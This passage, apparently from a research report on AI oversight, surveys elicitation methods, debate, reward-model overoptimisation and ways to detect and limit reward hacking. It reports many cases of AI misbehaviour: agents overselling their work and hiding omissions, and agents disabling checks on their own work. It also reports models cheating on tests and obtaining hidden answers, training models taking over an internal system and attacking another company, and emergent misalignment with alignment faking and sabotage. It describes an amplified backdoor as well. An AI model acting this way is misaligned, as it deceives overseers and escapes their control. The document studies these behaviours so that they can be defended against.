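Suppose there are four claims and the model gives each hidden label a probability of 90%. Then α·P is 50 × 4 × ln 0.9, or about −21. If the model gives each label only 60%, α·P is about −102, so the first set of labels scores far higher. Each contradiction lowers the score by only a point or two, which helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that relying on the score alone left many contradictions in place.

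The algorithm therefore repairs contradictions directly. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradiction that results. It keeps the change if U rises. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers U, mostly early in the search, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

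Without the rule against contradictions, the search can end up labeling everything true, because identical labels are easy to predict. This happened almost every time on a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, but rarely on a test of truthfulness.

Training on the labels from this search worked about as well as training on correct ones:

| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
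|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The human labels in the third row came from one person per example, while the test used the majority view of four people. In the fourth row, people got only 60% of the pairs right. Wen and colleagues chose that task to see whether the method could bring out an ability that people lack, and it did.

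They also used the method to label 5,000 pairs of answers and train a reward model, then used that model as the verifier when training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another reward model, so they are weaker evidence than the results in the table.

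The reward models themselves differed more worryingly on two especially hard test sets. The Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66% of the time, while most of the others, including those trained without human labels, scored close to chance. Good human labels therefore still helped most on some of the hardest cases.

### Why a consistent falsehood can win

The score U has no term for truth. Suppose the claims concern popular myths, such as the idea that goldfish forget everything within seconds. The claims could be labelled by what is true or by what most people believe. Both sets of labels follow a clear rule and can avoid contradictions. A model trained on a lot of human writing may be able to predict either set, and the search will favour the one the model predicts more easily.

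The search can also miss what the developer wants when nothing would lead the model to apply that standard. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem this reader would prefer.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the most coherent labels were not the most accurate. It used ICM to predict how different personas would answer survey questions, then asked people for the correct labels on the four questions where the method was least confident. It then fixed those labels and ran the search again. For the three personas with the worst results, accuracy rose (by 33% for Nigeria) while coherence fell. The extra labels made no significant difference for the other personas.

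*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why coherence works. According to the theory, favouring coherent answers keeps a model from fitting a few labels too closely, and works best when the original model is a good guide to how the data arose. The best guide we have is a model trained on an enormous amount of text. This is a good reason to trust the method on school mathematics, but a much weaker one on a research question where most of the published text is wrong.

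### Three challenges and two hopes

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (March 2026) tested whether these methods still work under conditions that real tasks are likely to have. Most earlier tests used tidy data, in which truth was the most obvious difference between claims, true and false claims were equally common, and every question had an answer. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removes each of these advantages in turn.

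The team used two families of methods on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With prompting methods, they asked the model whether a claim is true. One of these methods feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples over several rounds, which is similar to ICM but takes less compute. With probing methods, they searched the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, for a direction that separates true claims from false ones. An unsupervised probe might use a direction that gives opposite, confident scores to a claim and its denial. They trained the easy-to-hard probe on labelled claims about which of two numbers is larger.

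One experiment tested whether features more noticeable than truth reduce accuracy. It used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added to the prompt that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, presumably because a professor's opinion stands out more to the model.

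The same thing happened with natural data. One set contained political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method sorted the statements mostly by political leaning. On a set of online comments, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least about as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness.

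A developer who wants to catch malicious code may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones. The team simulated this with sets of computer command sequences that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 75%. It reached 87% on the larger model because it never used the unbalanced examples, but it reached only 67% on the smaller one.

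Results on mathematics were less predictable. Unsupervised probes did as well or better when all their training examples were wrong solutions, but clearly worse when all were right. In the command data, a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so differences in style may have affected the rankings.

**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to opinions. The team measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics:

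relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

G is the set of scores for mathematics, and X is an equal mixture of those scores and the scores for opinions. The result is close to 1 if the method is confident only about mathematics, and 0.5 if it treats both alike. Every method scored below 0.6, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong. The prompting method that reused its own labels ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

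Canavan and colleagues hoped two remedies would help. Ensembling combines many probes, up to 256 in these tests, in case some of them detect truth. The other combines unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, so that labelled easy cases can rule out irrelevant features. For example, easy claims about numbers might show that political leaning is not what the developer wants. Both remedies sometimes helped. One kind of ensemble was the only method that favoured factual correctness over political leaning, but it failed on the online comments. No method was reliable on all three challenges.

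These results do not rule out the whole approach, because the team did not test ICM itself, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and the models answered without reasoning first. But the tests gave unsupervised probes one advantage. Such a probe does not show which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers used correct labels to choose the end that gave the better result. A developer without labels could also choose the wrong end, and would have no test score to reveal the mistake.

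### Helping a weaker judge

A critic can help a weak judge because a flaw is usually easier to confirm than to find. Showing that 8,051 is not prime takes 23 divisions if you try each prime in turn, ending with 83. Once a critic has named the factors, the judge can confirm that the number is not prime with one multiplication, 83 × 97.

In the simplest version, one model answers, another criticises the answer, and a weaker judge reads both. In a full debate, the two models reply to each other over several rounds. Both versions rely on the judge finding sound objections more convincing than false ones.

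*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the baseline, the model that wrote an answer also argued for it, without a critic. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

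The successful pairings differed from the failed ones in two ways. The critic was better at spotting wrong answers than the judge was alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In one failed pairing, the judge working alone did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the team reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique is more efficient when the aim is to label one answer. The explanation for why some pairings succeeded is still tentative, because there were only five pairings.

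Debate has also helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy did not improve. A vote among several people, weighted by confidence, reached 65.3%. However, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the judges' initial accuracy was low partly because the study arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

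Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. In groups of identical models, a judge that disagreed with all the others was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that debate helped people, by 6.9%. Its AI judges, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, scored 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the people. The benefit of debate seems to depend on the judge and topic, so developers have to test the combination they plan to use.

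A judge that grades fixed answers well may still grade badly during training, because the generator learns what convinces the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The trained model acted as both generator and critic, and the critic's reward rose whenever the generator's fell. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress in these runs. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the generator learned to fool the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed (74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap.

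The critic learned to fool the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the team capped them at 150 words. When the team weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the generator's answer. Letting the generator reply to the critic partly offset this. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They also found that a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth learned only slowly, so an honest critic with a good argument may still lose.

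### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can also break a large question into smaller ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one model writes a large change to a program and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The argument narrows until it depends on which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

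This fails if a dishonest model can break a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is wrong. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose one debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test can show both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. But neither can find the factor, so the opponent can only guess which range to challenge. If the debater divides the chosen range into ten twice more, the opponent has about one chance in a thousand of choosing the range that contains the factor every time. The judge sees an opponent who objects but cannot point to a mistake.

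In prover-estimator debate, the prover still divides the claim into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a small claim, which a person judges. The prover gains only by correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

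In the example, the estimator can assign each range a 90% probability of containing no factor, while being certain that at least one range contains one. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a range without one, where the estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. After another division into ten, the error falls to about one point, so the prover gains very little from hiding the flaw.

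Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match any dishonest prover on average, without using vastly more computation. An honest prover can win too, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only small doubts about the conclusion. If the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion must be at most ρ·ε, for some modest number ρ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of the studies find this is stable, with ρ = 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has ρ = 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the result.

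The protocol can therefore reject correct arguments of the second kind, which include many mathematical proofs. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so that number has to be small. The result is a theorem about idealised debaters, with no experiment to show that trained models would behave this way. The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error.

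### What would justify each method

The developer needs a small set of hard cases with labels they trust. These labels might come from slow expert review or from answers that have since become known. None of these cases should go into training. The table shows what to look for in them.

| Method | Evidence for using it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on easier cases | Gains hold up as the test cases get harder, including on the trusted hard cases | Gains shrink quickly with difficulty, or the hard cases need a different skill |
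| Labels from a weaker supervisor | The student is right in most of its disagreements with the supervisor | The student repeats the supervisor's mistakes, or gets worse as training continues |
| Labels that fit together | Labels match the trusted ones and do not change when the prompt mentions an expert's wrong opinion | Labels follow politics, length or popular belief, or are confident where no answer exists |
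| Critique or debate | The critic spots bad answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge checks its claims | The judge repeats what the critic says, or the longer argument usually wins |

For the chemistry company, a critic is probably the best place to start. Many faults in a research plan, such as a missing control or an impossible temperature, are easy to confirm once someone points them out. Training on shorter plans is reasonable if performance declines only slowly from one-week to one-month to one-year plans. Coherent labels are harder to justify, because the model may simply be labeling fashionable plans as good.

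Some tasks have no trusted cases. For example, the safety researchers who rated research proposals for *TASTE* agreed on which of two proposals was better only about half the time. A developer could still test a method on the most similar task that people can grade, adding distractions and unanswerable questions. If the method fails there, the developer should not use it on the harder task. If it passes, the developer could reasonably use it to suggest objections for people to consider, but would have little basis for letting it supply the reward in training.

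## Telling real gains from reward hacking

Suppose the chemistry company trains its model with a judge and a critic, and the average score of its research plans rises from 60 to 75. The plans may have improved. But the company may also have kept the training run that scored highest by chance, or the model may have learned to write plans that the judge scores higher but that are no better. Any of these could produce the same score, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart.

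### Better work, luck and exploitation

Luck tends to disappear when someone measures again. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model of why. Suppose an attempt's score is its true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. An attempt with a high score then probably had lucky noise as well as good quality. On average, the share of its lead that is real is

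Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance. If quality and noise vary equally, a plan that scores 20 points above average is only about 10 points better than average. A second, independent score would reveal this. If the luck lay in a whole training run, repeating the run with a new random seed would reveal it too. Some of the automated safety researchers at Anthropic did the opposite, and retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

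Exploitation survives a repeat, because the same verifier makes the same mistake again. Exposing it takes a verifier with different weaknesses.

| Source of the gain | Same verifier, measured afresh | Different verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Better work | Remains | Remains |
| Luck | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Exploitation | Remains | Shrinks |

Most gains are only partly real, so the company should look at how much of the 15 points remains after each test. It should also check whether an independent measure rises or falls. In the simple model, true quality always rises with the score, but more slowly. If an independent measure falls while the score keeps rising, ordinary luck cannot explain it, and exploitation is the likely cause.

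### How far to push a fallible score

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how this happens as optimisation continues. They needed far more judgments than they could buy from people, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human opinion. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, optimised against those, and tracked what the large one thought of the results. For best-of-n selection, the true gain followed a simple curve:

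true gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from what the model would normally write. The constant α is the rate at which selection improves quality at first, and β is the rate at which the improvement wears off. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

| Attempts (n) | d | True gain |
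|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten attempts bring most of the benefit. Going from 147 attempts to 1,000, nearly seven times as many, gives a slightly worse answer, while the smaller reward model's score keeps rising. The team chose the formula using data up to 1,000 attempts and then tested it successfully at 60,000. A similar formula, d(α − β log d), fitted the reinforcement learning results.

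Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at about the same distance d from its starting point. Penalising the generator for moving away from that starting point worked no better than stopping optimisation early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same decline even in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fit the results from these methods.

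Gao's team found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Under this law, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak by only about 40%. They conclude that d² should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The plain logarithm fitted their main results almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the precise formula. They also used a large model in place of people.

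Training can also fail much more suddenly than these smooth curves suggest. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a pass-or-fail judge in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and the habit became fixed within about 170 steps. In another experiment, the generator could alter its own verifier. After its early attempts to cheat failed, it went back to honest work for a while, then tried again and succeeded. By the end it was cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. A developer who checked only during the honest phase would have concluded that the danger had passed.

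### Checks that the loop never sees

A held-out check must play no part in improving the model, which is hard to ensure. If the chemistry company saves fifty versions of its model and keeps the one with the best held-out score, part of that version's lead is luck. The company should use one set of problems to choose a version and a separate set to measure the score it reports.

Averages can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models that trained on their own majority votes. Pooled results from three models showed that they lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Results are therefore worth comparing problem by problem.

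An easy way to test for reward hacking is to reword the answers without changing their content and score them again. In one experiment with a verifier that graded individual steps of reasoning, rewording eliminated 43% of the gain in reward, so that part of the gain had come from wording.

A judge from another model family is a better check than a second copy of the training judge, but models from different companies share many errors. A generator can also learn to fool a judge it has never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe generators trained with judges that reasoned before scoring. The generators' outputs also fooled the judge that the researchers had kept as the standard of true quality.

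Human audits, especially delayed ones, are the best protection against this. A month after each round, the company could take thirty plans at random, give experts a full day with each, and carry out a few inexpensive steps from them, since some faults appear only when someone tries to use the work. A delayed audit cannot guide every training step, but it also gives the generator fewer chances to learn what the auditors overlook.

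### Control runs with meaningless rewards

Even when a model's score rises on a sound test, the verifier may not be responsible for all of the gain. A developer can check by repeating the training with rewards that carry no information, such as coin flips. Any improvement in this control run must have come from something other than the verifier.

A model's accuracy can rise substantially even when it isn't rewarded for correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, so only 7.7 of those points depended on rewarding the right answers. Rewarding the model for matching a particular wrong answer added 24.1 points. Random rewards mostly did not help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

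One explanation for this is a habit the Qwen model had before training. It worked through problems by writing Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training made the habit more common even when the rewards were meaningless. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which tends to strengthen habits that are already common.

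In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so on a newer benchmark. When they trained it on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that other researchers also found that random rewards gave no consistent benefit and sometimes did harm.

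However, memorised tests seem to be only part of the answer. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated problems and two versions of an OLMo model, one saved shortly after the other. They trained both on the same attempts with the same random rewards, sixteen times each. When the attempts came from the later version, that version improved by 13.7 points on average and the earlier one by 2.9. The gain therefore depends on the starting model as well as the training method, which fits the view that such training can bring out abilities the model nearly has.

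Results varied widely between runs. When the attempts came from the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average, but in one run its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80%. A single control run is therefore almost useless. A developer needs to do several, report the average instead of the best result, and test on problems newer than the model.

A more basic limit of control runs is that they can't separate real learning from reward hacking. A generator can't exploit random rewards, so the difference between the real run and the control includes both what the generator properly learned and what it gained by fooling the verifier. If the chemistry company's plans improve just as much with random rewards, its judge added little. But the company still has to find out whether the extra improvement is real if the plans improve much more with the judge.

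### Graders who can be persuaded

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment left out another source of error: people sometimes approve work that only appears to be what they wanted. In a well-known early case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball instead learned to hover in front of it, which looked like grasping to the human judges.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models on human feedback using a standard method, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at the tasks. People's false positive rate rose by 24% on questions about a long text and by 18% on programming problems. So if the chemistry company measured its experts' error rate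 before training, that figure could be too low afterwards, even if the experts are just as careful.

Those judges were in a hurry and the models are now old, but Ryan Greenblatt describes similar problems with much more capable models in his essay for Redwood Research. He finds that they often oversell their work, especially on large tasks that are hard to check. For example, when he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts, usually the harder ones, and did not mention this in its report. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it had not.

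Having another AI review the work helped in simple cases. In harder ones, the reviewer sometimes believed a misleading report, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that involved cheating tended to achieve less but look better, so the reviewer's ratings could be a poor measure of progress.

Greenblatt himself gives most of the reasons not to generalise too quickly from this. The essay rests mainly on his own experience. He often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on unusually difficult tasks, and he expects the problems to be much rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. In many of his examples, it is unclear whether the model was misleading him or could not do the work. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding agent oversold its work less. He also worked mostly with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has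 since replaced with several newer versions.

Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is not much easier than doing it. That seems reasonable, because developers can train away only the overselling they notice.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public collection SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own staff. A language model judged each session against detailed written rules. It found that the agent severely oversold its work in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and, in 1.9%, seriously weakened a check on its work without permission, for instance by turning off a required review.

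In one case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a product's design. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. Each time, the agent invented an answer and saved it as the user's decision. The user was confused to find decisions about questions they had never been asked.

A rate of 1.8% is low for one session, but a team that runs a hundred sessions has an 84% chance of at least one severe case, if the sessions are typical and independent. The 1.8% rate also leaves out much of what Greenblatt describes. Transluce did not measure laziness, found omissions hard to detect, and counted a case as severe only if the session record proved it. But one user's sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, so that rate may not be typical. Both accounts can be right, since most programming is easier to check than the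 work Greenblatt was doing.

### Whether abler models cheat more

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate a verifier, which they did not expect their own models to do. Current agents can do this. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a test in which a model cheated in 80% of its attempts. Asking it not to cheat made no difference, and when METR told it to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended, it cheated in 95%.

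These figures appear in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. The review also covers METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's software tasks, this model cheated more often than any other public model tested the same way, and it sometimes obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

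Cheating can account for a large part of a benchmark score. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. A score obtained that way is weak evidence of whether the model could solve a new problem, though looking up a solution may be sensible in ordinary work.

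Rogero finds good evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but mixed evidence on whether they cheat more often. Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more often, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench benchmark found the same general trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. A third study, SpecBench, found that more capable models cheated less.

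Part of the disagreement may come from differences in task difficulty. Another study in the review found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions. If the tasks stay the same, a more capable model has less reason to cheat because it can solve more of them honestly. If developers keep giving it harder tasks, it gets stuck just as often and has more ways to cheat. Task difficulty would not explain the exceptions for particular companies, which suggest that training matters too. Developers should therefore test for cheating on tasks as hard as those in the training loop.

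### What to do after finding a hack

The developer should stop the training run before trying to fix the reward hacking. Every further training step can strengthen the habit, and a partial fix may only lead the generator to find another way to hack the reward. Rogero describes a severe example at OpenAI. For over two months, models in training misused an internal software system, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It removed the models' access and fixed the weaknesses, but continued training. Within days the models were communicating through the same system in a new way, and soon they reached the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

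Next, someone should read the highest-scoring attempts, because choosing attempts by score concentrates the verifier's mistakes there. Some hacks are obvious. In the experiment where half of the runs collapsed, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. Others are easier to see when several attempts are compared. According to Gupta and Joshi, showing an AI detector ten attempts together raised its score on a standard measure of accuracy from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The detector still did badly on hacks that depended on the meaning of the code, so people should read some of the attempts too. Greenblatt's experience suggests telling reviewers, human or AI, which kinds of cheating to look for.

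The reading should show which mistake the verifier is making, so the developer can repair it. A few repairs may prevent many of the errors. In one study of programming tests, fixing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the expected wrongful acceptances. But a repair can also make the verifier reject correct work. When language models wrote replacement tests in another study, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct. The developer should therefore run the repaired verifier on known good work as well as on the hack.

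Fixing one hack does not make a verifier safe. In the study of the collapsing runs, retraining the judge on the tricks that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two sets of problems. A fresh search then found new tricks that fooled the retrained judges about 9% to 31% of the time.

After repairing a verifier, the developer should use it to rescore saved attempts from the whole run, including the rejected ones. Suppose the chemistry company finds that its judge gave plans credit for mentioning any control experiment, even one that made no sense. The old judge's average score rose from 60 to 75. On the same plans, the repaired judge's average rises from 58 to 66 by the middle of the run and then falls to 62. So 4 of the 15 points of improvement remain, and the company would have done better to stop halfway. The halfway version is also the natural place to restart. In the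 planted-error experiments of Egashira and colleagues, generators kept using a trick even when a perfect verifier scored every second step, so repairing the verifier may not remove a habit the model has already learned.

Finally, the developer should discard training data that the hack has contaminated. This includes the wrongly rewarded attempts and anything built from them, such as examples for training the next model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained six models on another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true success instead of by the verifier's score prevented this.

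OpenAI saw a harmless version of the same problem in early 2026. A reward model it had trained to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company then used some of those answers to train new models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. A habit of overselling would spread in the same way and be much harder to notice than goblins. Rewarded cheating can also affect how a model behaves on unrelated tasks.

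## What rewarded cheating teaches a model, and how to limit it

When a hack goes unnoticed, it wastes a round of training and can grow from a rare trick into the model's usual method. The model may also learn a broader lesson, such as that passing the test matters more than doing the work.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) measured how far a rare habit can grow. Zhang first trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on examples of consulting an outside tool that an attacker controlled. After this training, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. But the tool gave correct answers, so consulting it earned more reward than working alone. After ordinary reinforcement learning, in which nobody tampered with the tasks or rewards, the attack succeeded 40% to 98% of the time on tasks like those in training and 13% to 30% of the time on separate tests. The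 tool's replies could also teach the model to favour certain brands, even when it later worked without the tool.

The experiment shows that a habit can be almost undetectable before training and dominant afterwards. Zhang planted the habit, so the experiment can't show how often training amplifies an accidental one. AI auditors were little help, since only 4.5% of the cases they flagged were real.

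### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In an early case, GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user, and it then also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested whether reward hacking could have a similar effect.

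They started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in the prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that the testing software counted as success. They then ran reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

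Around the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained or asked for. About half of its responses to questions about its goals included private reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios.

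The team then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to the summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), bad behaviour disappeared in tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

The likely reason is that the safety training covered only chats. A chat about ethics looks very different from a folder of code with failing tests, which is where the model had learned to cheat. A model can earn a high reward in both kinds of training by behaving well in chats and badly in code. Safety training with more varied prompts worked better.

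The tasks and training method in this study were real, but the researchers made cheating much more likely by describing the tricks and choosing vulnerable tasks. The results show what can happen once cheating is common, but they don't measure how often it becomes common in normal development. Describing the tricks may be less artificial than it seems, because the ordinary training data of newer models probably includes text about reward hacking.

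### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

MacDiarmid's team limited the damage by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for fine-tuning on examples of cheating. The developer changes each training prompt to ask for code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs, then leaves this request out when people use the model.

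The proposed explanation is that models have learned from human writing that cheating tends to accompany other bad behaviour. Rewarding a model for cheating against its instructions may therefore strengthen a whole character that deceives people and ignores their wishes. But a model can take the same shortcut and still be helpful if its instructions allow it, much as an honest person can bluff in poker.

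For example, the chemistry company could tell its model during training to include whatever the judge rewards, useful or not. Because the judge gave credit even for senseless control experiments, the model would still learn to add them, but it would be following instructions.

In Anthropic's experiment, inoculation reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model was cheating more than 99% of the time. Inoculation therefore limits what else the model learns from cheating, but it does not make the training useful, because a model gets little practice at solving tasks when it cheats on nearly all of them. Anthropic has since begun to use inoculation when training Claude.

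Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training were better at preventing the model from learning it. A developer can therefore test several prompts on the model before training, which takes much less compute than a training run for each.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests inoculating the model earlier, before it learns from examples of risky advice. In one comparison, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 49% to 21% on questions like those in the examples, and from 41% to 17% on other questions. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the first kind of question and about equally well on the second.

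### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Anthropic tested its model without the inoculation prompt, while Dubiński and colleagues studied what happens when the prompt, or something like it, appears again after training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those examples. Most of the models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so.

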